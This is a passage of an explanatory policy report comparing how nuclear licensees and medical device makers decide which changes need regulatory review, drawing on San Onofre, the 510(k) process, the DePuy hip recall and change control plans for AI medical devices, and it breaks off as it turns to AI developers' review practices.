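On 31 January 2012, operators in Unit 3 detected a leak from a steam generator tube and shut the reactor down. The generator had run for 11 months. Inspectors found that tubes had been rubbing against each other, and eight tubes failed pressure tests, so they might have given way in some accidents. Unit 2 was already shut for refuelling, and its tubes also showed unexpected wear.

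The leak caused no significant release outside the plant, according to the official who then headed the NRC's reactor office. But Edison never restarted either reactor. On 7 June 2013 it announced that both would close permanently, although their licences ran until 2022.

Edison and Mitsubishi traced the damage to the flow of steam and water around the tubes. The flow made the tubes vibrate sideways, and the support bars did not press on them firmly enough to prevent it. Mitsubishi's computer model had calculated the flow incorrectly, so the generators had much less margin against vibration than their designers believed. The NRC cited Edison for failing to verify the design, a violation of quality assurance rules that are separate from 50.59.

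### Whether Edison screened the change correctly

After the leak, NRC inspectors examined Edison's decision to replace one stress program, ANSYS, with another, ABAQUS. Edison said it had changed only an element of the existing method and that the two programs' results agreed to within 1%. The inspectors decided that ABAQUS was a different method, so it needed existing NRC approval for the intended application.

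The inspectors accepted the switch anyway, because the NRC had approved ABAQUS at Comanche Peak, a plant in Texas, to calculate how pipes would move after a rupture. They recorded a minor violation because Edison had not documented any such approval. The Inspector General objected that the rule requires approval for the "intended" application, while the inspectors had relied on approval for a "similar" one. The engineer who wrote up the inspectors' conclusion told the inquiry that the inspection plan was "probably flawed". But the acting head of the NRC's reactor office thought Edison had been right to call the switch a change of element, so experts within the agency that wrote the rule disagreed about which test applied.

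The Inspector General's more serious finding was that Edison's screening had omitted at least 14 changes of calculation method shown in the plant's safety report. An experienced NRC inspector thought that Edison should have screened at least 15 of the 41 computer codes in one section. Some of these might have needed no evaluation, but by 2014 the NRC no longer had enough information to tell. The Inspector General found "no assurance" that the NRC had been right in 2009 to conclude that Edison did not need an amendment, but did not conclude that Edison had needed one.

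That conclusion came from a routine inspection at San Onofre in the summer of 2009, in which three inspectors, one of them still in training, reviewed 35 items. The one who took the steam generators was on roughly his second inspection of this kind and spent two or three days on them. He said he would have searched the safety report for "steam generator" and read each passage that came up. The team checked only 15 changes that Edison had screened out, or about one in 190 of the roughly 2,850 screenings that two reactors would produce, at the average rate, in the three years between inspections.

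Like Millstone's, San Onofre's safety report was missing changes made to the plant. The deputy head of the NRC's regional office in 2012 said his staff had noticed that the report left out many changes made to the steam generators over 25 years. NRC project managers were supposed to review updates to these reports within 90 days. The Inspector General checked 21 recent updates from various plants and found that the managers had met the deadline for five.

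The NRC staff gave their final answer in October 2015, more than two years after the plant closed. They found Edison's conclusion consistent with 50.59, but decided it wasn't worth doing the further work needed to establish whether the gaps the Inspector General had identified were violations or would have required an amendment. Because they left those questions open, their answer is weaker support for Edison's conclusion than it sounds.

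In May 2013 the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board, the NRC's panel of administrative judges, ruled on Edison's later plan to restart Unit 2. It held that the NRC's process for approving the restart was in effect a licence amendment proceeding, which would have entitled opponents to seek a hearing. The commissioners vacated the ruling after the plant closed. The board did not rule on the original screening, because the commissioners had sent that question to the staff.

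Some of the disagreement was about hindsight. The 2012 deputy believed that Edison had breached the second criterion, because the new generators really were more likely to malfunction. Some of his colleagues agreed but thought Edison could not have known. What Edison could have known matters more for deciding whether to punish it than for judging the screening system, which is supposed to stop dangerous changes whether or not the licensee recognises the danger.

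### Would prior approval have caught the error?

Prior approval would have prevented the leak only if Edison had sent the NRC the faulty part of the design and a reviewer had found the fault.

The eighth criterion would not have required Edison to send the flow calculation to the NRC, even if Edison had applied it perfectly. San Onofre's final safety analysis report (FSAR) did not describe how engineers had modelled the flow in the old generators. As one NRC inspector told the Inspector General, "if the methodology is not in the FSAR, they didn't depart from it". The disputed stress program, ABAQUS, was a separate matter, and an amendment limited to it might not have covered the flow model. In 2009 the NRC had reviewed two parts of the replacement, tube inspection and containment pressure, without discovering the problem. Only an application that covered the generators as a whole would clearly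 have given a reviewer the flow calculation.

Officials disagreed about what a full review would have changed. The head of the regional office at the time of the replacement thought reviewers would have noticed the limit for void fraction, the share of steam in the mixture around the tubes. The limit was 95%, and no other plant went above 90%. This is the strongest evidence that a full review would have helped, because the limit was unusual before anything broke and a reviewer could have questioned it without rerunning the model. He also said the NRC would not have approved the design, but he was speaking after it had failed. He accepted that an amendment review would not have validated it.

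The official who was deputy head of the regional office in 2014 was more doubtful. He said that if a licensee explains its model and reports a result, the NRC may accept that result, and its review would not find an error in the model or its inputs. The acting head of the reactor office also doubted that reviewers would have foreseen the wear.

After the leak, however, an NRC researcher ran an independent model of the generators and found inconsistencies with Edison's. This suggests that somebody could have found the error beforehand by repeating the calculation. A full amendment review would probably have produced questions about the void fraction, but it is much less certain that they would have led anyone to repeat the calculation. The chance that a reviewer notices an error (*r* in the formula from the first section) depends heavily on whether the reviewer reads the analysis or redoes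 it. Redoing it also raises the cost of the review (*c*).

The faulty model affected the screening as well as the design. The NRC staff argued in 2015 that 50.59 is not a way to verify a design, and that licensees must finish verification before they start screening. Edison had not verified its design adequately, so its engineers screened the generators without knowing about the vibration problem. An AI developer could make the same mistake if it uses a safety test's reassuring score to decide how closely to review that test, because an error in the test can then keep the result out of review.

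The regional head who had raised the issue of the void fraction wanted the NRC to consider requiring an amendment for every change to a major component of the reactor coolant system. No one would then have to judge whether such a change was minor, but the NRC would also have had to review dozens of steam generator replacements that caused no comparable trouble. The former head of the reactor office defended the existing system. He cited a review covering 12 years, in which the NRC had made 138 findings about the use of 50.59, all of low safety significance. But those findings came from inspections that sampled only a small part of what plants did, and the 2009 inspection at San Onofre had found nothing wrong.

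The NRC kept the rule. Its review of the lessons from San Onofre set out 17 actions, partly to better ensure that plants comply with 50.59 (summarised in NRC, 2015). The agency also considered having inspectors flag major modifications so that technical experts could examine them before the plant ran. The experts could then check a calculation like Mitsubishi's directly, whether or not the licensee had decided that the change needed approval.

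## How the FDA divides medical devices between clearance and full approval

At San Onofre, the company that bought the steam generators decided how much of the replacement the NRC would review. The maker of a new medical device has less say, because the FDA has usually decided in advance how closely it will examine each type of device. Many simple devices can go on sale without review. The FDA *clears* most of the rest after comparing them with devices already on the market. A small number need *premarket approval*, which requires the maker to provide evidence that the device itself is safe and works.

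### The three classes

The U.S. Code's *Classification of devices intended for human use* sorts devices by the rules that would give a "reasonable assurance" of their safety and effectiveness.

- **Class I:** The general rules for all devices, such as those on labelling and manufacturing, are enough. An elastic bandage is an example.
- **Class II:** The general rules are not enough, but the FDA knows enough about the device to write special ones, such as a performance standard or a registry of patients. Mercury thermometers are in this class.
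- **Class III:** The FDA does not know enough to write adequate rules, and the device either supports life, is important for preventing serious damage to health, or could pose an unreasonable risk. Replacement heart valves are an example.

A device therefore goes into Class III only if there is a gap in knowledge about it and the stakes are high. If the FDA knows equally little about a device that could do no serious harm, the device goes into Class I. The nuclear rule is more lenient about such gaps, since its second criterion can let a poorly understood change go ahead without approval.

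The FDA assigns the classes with advice from panels of outside experts. Each panel also has a consumer representative and an industry representative, who cannot vote. The FDA publishes the panel's recommendation, takes public comments and then decides. It has classified about 1,700 types of device this way, according to the FDA's *Classify Your Medical Device*. It can move a type to another class when new information appears.

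A new device is in Class III by default if nothing like it was on sale before 28 May 1976, the date of the law that set up this system. It leaves Class III only if the FDA finds it equivalent to a device in a lower class or classifies it lower.

The maker still has some influence over the class, because the class depends on what the device is for, and the FDA judges that mainly from the label the maker proposes. A company could describe a scalpel as a tool for cutting tissue or, more narrowly, for cutting the cornea. If the FDA thinks doctors will probably use a device in a harmful way that the label leaves out, it can require a warning, but it must still clear the device if it is otherwise equivalent.

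### Four routes to market

The least demanding route is exemption from review before sale, which covers about 74% of Class I device types and some in Class II. The maker checks that its product fits an exempt type and stays within the limits of the exemption.

Most other devices in Classes I and II go through *510(k) clearance*, named after a section of the device law. The maker picks a *predicate*, a device already legally on sale, and argues that the new device is *substantially equivalent* to it. The two must have the same intended use. If they also have the same technology, they count as substantially equivalent. If the new device's materials, design, energy source or other features differ significantly, the maker must show that it is as safe and effective as the predicate and does not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness.

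Suppose a company has designed a pump that feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a rate the nurse sets. An older pump does the same job with a different motor. The company could submit bench tests showing that the new motor delivers the drug as accurately as the old one, and the FDA would probably find the pumps equivalent. If the new pump also had software that chose the dose, the FDA would probably not find them equivalent, because whether a machine can choose a safe dose was not a question for the old pump. In these reviews, the law lets the FDA ask only for the minimum information it needs to decide on equivalence.

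*De Novo classification* is for low- to moderate-risk devices that have no suitable predicate. The maker proposes a class and, for Class II, drafts the special rules. If the FDA agrees, the device can be sold and becomes a predicate. The first company to make a new type of device therefore goes through a fuller review, while its competitors can follow with a 510(k).

Class III devices normally need premarket approval (PMA), for which the FDA weighs the probable benefit to patients against the probable risk. Evidence of effectiveness usually has to come from well-controlled studies, including clinical studies where appropriate, but the FDA may accept other valid scientific evidence.

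Class III types that were already on sale in 1976 are an exception. Congress let them stay on the market while they waited for a full review. Until the FDA orders makers of a particular type to apply for premarket approval, they can sell new versions through a 510(k). For many of these devices, the maker must certify that it has searched for evidence of harm from the type and summarise what it found.

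### Clearance is also prior approval

A company using the 510(k) route cannot sell its device until the FDA issues an order finding it equivalent, and the FDA can refuse. People sometimes wrongly describe the route as a way to avoid FDA review, partly because its official name, "premarket notification", suggests that notifying the agency is enough.

Clearance and premarket approval are both forms of prior approval. They differ in the depth of review, which the FDA sets for a whole category of devices before any company applies. Exemption is closer to self-screening, because the maker decides whether its product fits an exempt type, but the FDA writes the list of those types. Makers have more discretion once a device is on sale, when they decide which changes need a new submission.

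Sorting devices by category makes it harder for a company to argue its way into a lighter review. Edison's engineers could mark seven criteria "N/A" for their own generators, but a company that makes heart valves cannot move heart valves out of Class III. The weakness is that devices in the same category can differ in ways nobody considered when the FDA created it.

### Numbers, times and fees

The FDA's *Quarterly Update on Medical Device Performance Goals* (2026) groups applications by the fiscal year (October to September) in which they arrived. The table uses fiscal 2024, the latest year in which nearly all cases have a decision. The fees, from the FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)*, have been in force since 1 October 2026. The PMA row includes requests for major changes to already approved devices.

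| Route | Applications | Result | Average days to a decision | Standard fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | 3,554 | 2,886 cleared, 141 refused | 144 | $28,653 |
| De Novo | 78 | 29 granted, 18 declined | 248 | $191,020 |
| PMA | 69 | 9 of 65 decisions were "not approvable" | 320 (without a panel meeting) | $636,732 |

Most of the remaining 510(k) and De Novo applications ended because the company withdrew them or stopped answering the FDA's questions. The FDA cleared 95% of the 510(k)s it ruled on, but about 83% of those it accepted for review. The average 510(k) went through 1.7 rounds of review, so the FDA sent many back with questions before clearing them.

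These day counts include time the FDA spent waiting for the company. Without that time, the averages are 75 days for a 510(k), 121 for a De Novo and 171 for a PMA. A PMA takes the FDA a little over twice as long as a 510(k), although the fee is 22 times as high. Calendar days are a poor measure of reviewers' work, so the difference in depth could be much larger than the difference in time.

Volumes have grown slightly since. The FDA received 3,966 510(k)s in fiscal 2025, excluding those that FDA-accredited private reviewers had examined first, or 4,151 by the broader count in its *Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY2028-2032 (MDUFA VI)*. Emergo by UL, a consultancy, counted 3,238 clearances, 27 De Novo grants and 41 original PMAs in calendar 2025, so clearance, the lighter route, accounted for about 98% of these authorisations.

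Waiting times may be getting longer. The investment bank BTIG found that PMAs took an average of 599 days in the first half of 2026, up from 402 the year before, according to MedTech Dive. The FDA approved only 23 devices through PMAs in those six months, and a few very slow cases raised the average. The average for 510(k)s rose by about a week, to 156 days. MedTech Dive also reports that a draft agreement between the FDA and the industry would lower the target for 510(k)s from 128 days to 112 between 2028 and 2032 and leave the PMA target at 285.

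A company whose device might qualify for either route saves about $608,000 in fees by using a 510(k), and may also avoid a clinical trial. It therefore has a strong reason to look for a predicate and to design its device to be similar enough to one to qualify.

### Do dangerous devices get through the lighter route?

*Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process* (Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen, 2011) provides the best-known evidence. It covers every recall from 2005 to 2009 that the FDA thought could involve serious health problems or death, and traces how each device reached the market. Of the 113 recalls, 80 involved devices with 510(k) clearance and 21 involved devices with premarket approval. The rest were eight exempt devices and four counterfeit or other products, according to HMP Global Learning Network. Heart and blood vessel devices were the largest group, with 35 recalls (31%).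 Two-thirds of those had come through the 510(k) route, according to MedCity News (2011).

The researchers concluded that the system had critical flaws and wanted more rigorous testing of devices such as life-sustaining implants. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, replied that other analyses, one with industry ties, had found a good safety record for cleared devices, as Pharmaceutical Processing World reported.

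Estimating the risk of a cleared device requires comparing the 80 recalls with the number of devices cleared. Maisel's *510(k) Premarket Notification Analysis of FDA Recall Data*, written for an Institute of Medicine workshop, reports that the FDA cleared 48,402 devices between 1996 and 2009. Using that total gives about one high-risk recall for every 600 clearances. This figure is rough because some of the recalled devices may date from before 1996 and one device can have several recalls.

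Comparing the two routes is harder, and the answer can change completely with the choice of denominator. Dividing the recalls from 2005 to 2009 by Emergo's counts for 2025 illustrates this, although the results are not real recall rates because the years do not match.

| What counts as an authorisation | Recalls ÷ authorisations | Per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearances | 80 ÷ 3,238 | 25 |
| Original PMAs only | 21 ÷ 41 | 512 |
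| Original PMAs and the 2,210 later PMA supplements | 21 ÷ 2,251 | 9 |

Full approval looks about 20 times worse than clearance if you count only original PMAs, but almost three times better if you count supplements, which cover changes to approved devices. Neither comparison would be fair even if the years matched, because devices that need a PMA are more dangerous to begin with and counts of authorisations don't reflect how many patients use each device.

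Recalls also have many causes. A clinical trial before clearance would not have prevented a factory from contaminating a batch of syringes two years later, for example. To estimate how much safety is lost through the lighter route, researchers would need to know how many of the 80 problems a full review would have caught, and they can't determine that from the recall totals.

Even without recall rates, the study supports the narrower conclusion that a device's class is an unreliable guide to how bad its failure could be. Congress and the FDA intended the 510(k) route for devices of low or moderate risk, yet at least 80 recalls in five years involved cleared devices that could seriously injure or kill someone.

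At the FDA's request, the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, examined the 510(k) route and published *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* in July 2011. Its committee based its argument on the law rather than on recall counts. The committee noted that the FDA had never systematically assessed the safety and effectiveness of the devices on sale in 1976, so equivalence to one of them, or to a later device in the same line, could not establish that a new device was safe. It recommended replacing the route instead of repairing it, although it did not claim that cleared devices were generally unsafe. The FDA said it did not think the route should be eliminated, AdvaMed rejected the report's conclusions, and the route remains in place.

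Medical Xpress (2023) describes a later study of the predicates for more than 35,000 devices that the FDA cleared between 2003 and 2018. Recalls were about 81% more common among devices based on at least three predicates that were themselves under recall than among devices based on none. If the recall rate were 10% for devices with no such predicates, for example, it would be about 18% for those with three or more. Devices with several predicates, or with newer ones, also had more recalls.

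This design avoids the main weakness of the 2011 study because it compares cleared devices with each other and includes the total number of them. It still cannot prove that a bad predicate causes a bad device, because some kinds of device are harder to make safely, and both the predicate and its successor would then have more recalls. One possible explanation for the result for newer predicates is that when a device has been on sale for only a year, its faults have had little time to appear, so a successor can copy them before anyone knows about them.

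The law does little to prevent this. A device cannot serve as a predicate if the FDA has removed it from the market or a court has found it adulterated or misbranded, but a recall by the manufacturer does not disqualify it. Companies also did not have to disclose that a predicate was under recall, and the researchers suggested that they should provide more information. This would direct reviewers to the comparisons most likely to go wrong without lengthening every review.

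### The DePuy ASR hip

The ASR XL, an artificial hip made by the Johnson & Johnson company DePuy, had a metal ball that turned inside a metal cup. DePuy began selling it in the United States in 2005 after 510(k) clearance, without first testing it in a clinical trial. Metal-on-metal hips were in Class III, but they were one of the types already on sale in 1976, and the FDA had not yet ordered their makers to apply for premarket approval.

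The ASR's cup was shallower than those of most other hip implants. If a surgeon placed it at a slightly wrong angle, the ball could press on the rim and wear it away, releasing cobalt and chromium particles that damaged the surrounding tissue. DePuy recalled the hip worldwide in August 2010, after about 93,000 patients had received an ASR implant. In the joint registry for England and Wales, about 13% of patients with an ASR XL had needed another operation within five years.

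Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, traced the ASR hip's predicates, and their predicates in turn, and found 95 devices spanning more than five decades. Some of the earliest were metal-on-metal hips that surgeons had stopped using because they failed too often. A 510(k) can cite several predicates, so one may be the precedent for a cup's coating and another for the size of the ball, even if nobody has tested the combination in patients.

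Reviewing each step does not stop this cumulative drift. Suppose 4% of patients with an original hip implant need another operation within five years, and each new model's rate is a tenth higher than that of the model before. The second model's rate is 4.4%, which looks much the same, but after ten such steps the rate is 4% × 1.1¹⁰, or about 10.4%.

Requiring a clinical trial at every step would not solve the problem. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting the difference between failure rates of 4% and 4.4%, at the usual 5% significance level, would need about 39,000 patients with each hip. A trial comparing the tenth successor with the original would need only about 250 with each. The drift is much easier to detect across the whole chain than between one model and the next, but a 510(k) requires only a comparison with the chosen predicate. The NRC's ceiling on radiation doses works better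 here because it stays fixed while the plant changes. Nobody has shown that the ASR's failure rate rose in even steps like these, and its shallow cup may have caused much of the increase at once.

DePuy also sought approval for a closely related hip implant through the stricter route. In a resurfacing operation, the surgeon caps the top of the thigh bone instead of replacing it, and DePuy's resurfacing device used the ASR cup. Meier (2012) reported in the New York Times that in August 2009, while the ASR XL was still on sale, the FDA refused to approve the resurfacing device after reviewing the company's clinical data. The two routes led to opposite decisions about implants that shared a critical part. The comparison is imperfect because the other half of the implant was different and reviewers in 2009 had four more years of evidence. But the stricter route made the FDA examine results from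 patients, which the 510(k) review had not required.

Registries exposed the problem once the hip was on the market. They record how many people receive each implant and how many need another operation, so they provide the denominator that recall counts lack. Australia's registry had reported unusually high failure rates before DePuy withdrew the hip there in December 2009. This form of retrospective audit detected the problem, but only after tens of thousands of operations.

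The FDA ordered makers of metal-on-metal total hips to apply for premarket approval in 2016, forty years after Congress created the temporary exception. Part of the delay may be due to the procedure, since the U.S. Code requires the FDA to publish a proposed order and convene an expert panel before it can close the 510(k) route to such a device type. Until then, makers can keep seeking clearance for new devices by comparing them with ones already cleared.

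## How device makers decide whether a change needs FDA review

Makers usually change a device after the FDA clears it, for example by fixing software, switching suppliers or rewriting instructions. The FDA sets the class of a new device, but the maker initially decides whether each later change needs FDA review. This part of the system therefore relies on self-screening, as 10 CFR 50.59 does.

### What counts as a significant change

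On the 510(k) route, the FDA compares a new device with one already on sale. Under 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3), the maker of a device on this route needs a new 510(k) if a change "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" or is a major change in what the device is for. The maker must file at least 90 days before it plans to sell the changed device, according to MedDeviceGuide's copy of the regulation, *21 CFR 807 Subpart E* (2026), and cannot sell it until the FDA clears it.

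The word "affect" covers improvements as well as harm. Under the FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017), a change meant to reduce a known risk or significantly improve patients' results probably needs a new 510(k). Nuclear engineers, by contrast, screen for adverse effects, so they can usually make an improvement without prior approval. The FDA's approach makes sense if you doubt that makers can always tell an improvement from a mistake. But it also delays real improvements, because patients keep using the older version during the review.

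The word "significantly" has caused trouble for decades. In *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (1997), the FDA acknowledged that people interpret it subjectively and that its earlier attempts to explain it with broad principles had only partly worked, because devices and changes vary so much. The opposite approach would be to list an answer for every combination of device and change. With 1,700 types of device and 100 types of change, for example, the list would have 170,000 entries, and new technology would soon make it out of date. The FDA settled on a middle course, a flowchart of questions.

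The flowchart is advice, and a maker may use another method that satisfies the regulation. In October 2017 the FDA replaced the 1997 version with two guides, one for software changes and one for all other changes.

### One software change, two outcomes

Suppose a company makes a laboratory analyser, which mixes patients' samples with chemicals and measures the reaction. Customers want it to process more samples per hour. The company could move each sample faster from the loading area to the point where the machine draws it up, for a gain of 5%. Or it could give each sample less time to react, for a gain of 20%.

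Both options come from examples in the FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017). The FDA answers only the last question for each, so the other answers in this table are assumptions.

| Question | Faster delivery | Shorter reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity? | No | No |
| 2. Does it only return the device to its cleared specification? | No | No |
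| 3a. Does it create or alter a risk of serious harm that the cleared device does not already control? | No | No |
| 3b. Does it add or alter a safeguard needed to prevent serious harm? | No | No |
| 4. Could it significantly affect how well the device does its medical job? | No | Yes |
| **Outcome** | **Document and proceed** | **Submit a new 510(k)** |

A company that answers "yes" to either of the first two questions can normally document the change and proceed. If it answers "yes" to any of the others, it probably has to submit the change for FDA review.

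Faster delivery passes because the sample still reacts for as long, so the test result should be the same. A shorter reaction could change the result and lead a doctor to choose the wrong treatment. The company might well have stopped at question 3a for that reason, but if it didn't, the last question is a second chance to notice the problem. The size of the speed gain matters much less than how the company achieves it, so even a 5% gain from a shorter reaction could need a new 510(k).

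Before proceeding with the faster delivery, the company should check for other warning signs. A complete rewrite of an important algorithm may need clearance even if the company claims the same performance. Large changes to the software's test scripts can be a sign that the software has changed more than the description suggests. The FDA also warns that changes to code without clear boundaries between its parts are more likely to have unexpected effects.

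### How the questions treat uncertain risks

The answer to Question 3a is "yes" only if the change meets three conditions. It must create or alter a hazard or a cause of one. The possible harm must be serious, such as death, permanent impairment or an injury that needs professional treatment. And the safeguards in the cleared device must not already reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

The nuclear industry struggled to say whether digital controls would fail more often than analogue ones, but device makers can work around this problem. The FDA accepts that traditional statistics cannot determine the probability of a software failure, and advises makers to judge risk by severity alone if they cannot estimate the overall probability of harm. So a company can't dismiss a potentially fatal bug by guessing that it will be rare. As a result, more changes go to the FDA, including some whose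 real risk is tiny, but makers don't have to base the decision on an invented probability.

The answer to question 2 depends heavily on the specification. The FDA gives two examples of nearly the same bug, in which an analyser mixes new records about its chemicals with old ones. In the first, the programmers made a coding error, so the company can fix it and document the change. In the second, the programmers followed a badly worded requirement. Rewriting the requirement and adding a database changes the specification, so the company must continue to question 3. A vague specification can cause problems, much as an incomplete safety report did at nuclear plants, because both serve as the approved basis for judging changes.

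One of the FDA's examples applies question 3b to a surgical robot. Two sets of sensors track the robot's movements, and it stops if they disagree by more than a set amount. Sometimes it stops unnecessarily, which distracts the surgeon. The maker improves the calculation to reduce these false stops, and the tip of the instrument still stays within the cleared limit on its movement after a component fails. The answer is "no", and the maker goes on to question 4.

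In the matching example, the maker reduces false stops by widening the limit itself. The maker concludes from its own analysis that the wider limit is still safe, but the FDA says the maker should submit a new 510(k) because the change weakens a safeguard that the cleared device relied on. As under 50.59, a change can need review even if the maker is right that it is safe.

Good test results can't exempt a change from FDA review, but unexpected ones can lead to it. If the initial assessment finds that a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, the maker must submit it even if every test goes well. If the assessment finds no such effect but routine testing produces unexpected results, the maker should go through the questions again. This is sensible because a company could otherwise keep designing tests until one let it skip review. The process still depends on the maker's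 judgement, because the maker writes the initial assessment and can't include a hazard that nobody thought of.

### The comparison and the record

For each change, the maker compares the device with the version the FDA most recently cleared, which limits how far small changes can add up without review. Suppose the FDA cleared a drug pump that sounds an alarm within 10 seconds of a blockage, and each of four software updates adds one second. Each update looks minor compared with the previous version, but after the fourth, the alarm can take 14 seconds, 40% longer than in the cleared version. The maker must submit a new 510(k) once the combined effect crosses the threshold, even if no single update does.

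If the FDA clears the 14-second pump, that version becomes the new starting point. The FDA has then had a chance to consider the slower alarm, but devices can still drift across several clearances, as metal-on-metal hips may have.

When makers change several things at once, they must also consider the changes together. If only one change needs a new 510(k), they can go ahead with the others, as long as those work independently of it. The new 510(k) should mention earlier changes to anything that the device's first 510(k) would have described, such as a warning on the label. The FDA does not expect it to mention changes such as a different resistor or printer driver.

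When a maker decides not to submit, it must write down its reasons and keep them on file, and an FDA investigator can ask to see them. The manufacturing rules behind this duty changed on 2 February 2026, when the FDA adopted ISO 13485, an international quality standard, but the agency considers the new requirements substantially similar to the old ones.

For 510(k) devices, the FDA's software guide has no equivalent of the regular reports that nuclear licensees send the NRC. If a maker wrongly decides that a change doesn't need review, the FDA may not find out until an inspector happens to pick that file, the maker submits its next 510(k), or somebody is hurt.

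Olympus sold a redesigned duodenoscope without a new 510(k), and reports later linked the scope to infections. A duodenoscope is a flexible tube with a camera that doctors pass through a patient's mouth into the small intestine. Hospitals clean and reuse it, and a redesign could make it harder to clean without affecting the picture. An engineer who considered only the picture would miss that risk. In its general guide, the FDA tells makers to look for such side effects.

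The order of events does not prove that the redesign caused the infections or that a review would have prevented them. Showing both would take a comparison with infection rates for the older model and some reason to think that reviewers would have asked for the right cleaning tests. Similarly, a full review at San Onofre might have accepted the faulty calculation. But without a submission, the FDA could not ask about the redesign before sales began.

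### More than two routes for fully approved devices

Makers of devices with premarket approval (PMA), the stricter route to market, have more options for handling a change than submitting it for review or documenting it. Under 21 CFR 814.39, they normally need the FDA's approval for any change that affects safety or effectiveness. This threshold is lower than for a 510(k) device because the effect doesn't have to be significant, but the FDA reviews many of the changes lightly. This table summarises the main options in the FDA's *PMA Supplements and Amendments*.

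| Route | Typical change | When the maker can go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Document to file | Clearer wording in a factory procedure | At once |
| Annual report | An editorial change to the label that does not affect safety or effectiveness | At once, with a report to the FDA afterwards |
| 30-day notice | A manufacturing method that affects safety or effectiveness | 30 days after the FDA receives the notice, unless it objects |
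| Special supplement ("changes being effected") | A stronger warning or an added quality check | When the FDA confirms that the change qualifies, before it approves it |
| Real-time supplement | A minor change to design or software | After a joint review with the FDA, usually at a meeting |
| 180-day supplement | A significant change to materials, design or software | After in-depth review and approval |
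| Panel-track supplement | A new medical use that needs substantial clinical data | After a full review, possibly with outside experts |
| New PMA | A new generation of the device | After approval of a complete new application |

The FDA chooses between these routes mainly by asking what data would show that the changed device is safe and effective. If the original clinical trial still applies and the maker needs only new laboratory tests, a 180-day supplement is usually enough. If the maker needs substantial new clinical data, the change goes to the panel track. This question is easier to apply than asking how important the change is, because engineers and reviewers can discuss which experiment is missing.

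A maker that files a 30-day notice can go ahead with the change unless the FDA objects within the 30 days that the notice is inadequate. If the FDA objects but the notice already contains suitable data, the notice becomes a supplement with a 135-day review. The notice gives a reviewer a chance to stop a change before it happens without making every maker wait for a written answer, whereas a nuclear licensee's report usually arrives after the change. This works only if the FDA has enough staff to read the notices in time.

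The special supplement lets a maker put some improvements, such as a new warning, into effect before the FDA finishes its review, so patients benefit sooner. The FDA limits this route to certain changes to labels and manufacturing, where a mistake is usually easier to reverse than in a new design. A fix for a battery fault still has to wait for a decision, because it is among the FDA's examples for real-time supplements.

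The FDA also considers a company's record. When a maker moves production to a new factory, the agency decides whether to inspect it first by looking at earlier inspection results, relevant recalls and the risk of the work done there.

Most reviews of PMA devices are of changes. There were about 54 supplements for every original approval in 2025, based on Emergo's counts. Makers must also file yearly reports to keep their approval, and FDA guidance describes how staff generally review them. These reports give the FDA a regular chance, which it lacks for 510(k) devices, to spot changes that should have gone through a stricter route.

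Having so many routes also causes filing errors. The FDA says that makers have mislabelled a significant number of PMA documents, for example by confusing a supplement with an amendment to a pending application, and that it loses time reprocessing them.

### Approving changes to AI devices in advance

All these procedures work less well for software that learns from data, because its maker may want to retrain it every few months. A *predetermined change control plan*, which the maker submits with its application for the device, lets the FDA review such updates in advance. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to authorise these plans, and the FDA's *Medical Devices; Technical Amendments* (2024) updated the regulations to match. A maker doesn't need a new 510(k) or PMA supplement for a change that is consistent with its authorised plan, but the ordinary rules still apply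 to any other change.

The latest guidance for AI devices is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued in August of that year. A plan should contain:

- a description of the changes the maker intends to make;
- the method it will use to develop, test and release them;
- an assessment of their likely effects.

The previous edition, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), divides the second part of the plan into data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. The maker should also link each planned change to the part of the method that covers it, so it can't use a careful test promised for one kind of update to justify another.

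In an invented example, a company sells software that examines photographs of moles and flags possible melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Its plan allows it to retrain the software on more photographs from the same type of camera. The company must test each new version on photographs of 400 melanomas and 1,600 harmless moles that it did not use in training. It may release the version only if the software flags at least 90% of the melanomas and leaves at least 80% of the harmless moles unflagged.

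The first retrained version flags 92% of the melanomas and passes 81% of the harmless moles, so the company can release it without asking the FDA. The second flags 94% but passes only 75%, so the company cannot release it under the plan, even if its engineers think finding more cancers is worth the extra false alarms. The third version would accept photographs from mobile phones. The plan does not cover phones, so the company has to go through the usual questions even if the test scores are good.

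The main advantage of such a plan is that the company agrees to the limits before it knows the results. After it has paid for an update and wants to sell it, the company only has to decide whether the update fits the plan, rather than whether it is "significant". This is a narrower question, and an inspector can check the answer more easily later. The NRC's July 2026 proposal would give nuclear licensees something similar for their calculation methods.

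The limits can still fail if the company tests too many versions. A retrained model that really catches only 88% of melanomas would reach 90% by luck about 12% of the time on a test with 400 melanomas. If the company trained ten such models and planned to release one that passed, the chance that at least one would pass could be as high as about 70%, though it would be lower if the models tended to make mistakes on the same photographs. A good plan would therefore limit the number of attempts or require fresh photographs for each one.

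An average can also hide a serious decline for one group of patients. Suppose 40 of the 400 melanomas are on dark skin. The cleared software catches 36 of those and 324 of the other 360, or 90% overall. A new version catches only 28 of the melanomas on dark skin but 333 of the others. It passes because its total rises from 360 to 361, although it misses 12 of the 40 cancers on dark skin instead of 4. The FDA wants the method to keep a device safe and effective for all groups of its intended patients, so the plan would need separate limits for each group.

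Change control plans are spreading beyond AI. In August 2024, the FDA published draft guidance on using them for medical devices in general (FDA, 2024). The agency reported strong interest from makers of AI devices, but interest doesn't commit a company to using a plan, and Medtech Insight's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?* suggested that companies might wait and see. Preparing a plan takes more work at the start, and a company recovers that effort only if it can predict which changes it will want to make.

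## What AI developers and AI laws send for review today

AI companies mostly reserve closer review for whole models, whereas the nuclear and medical device rules apply to each change a company makes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind increase scrutiny when a model may have a dangerous ability, or when it is about to gain more access or more users. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, much of the testing still takes place inside the companies, which also make the decisions that follow.

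### Capability levels at OpenAI

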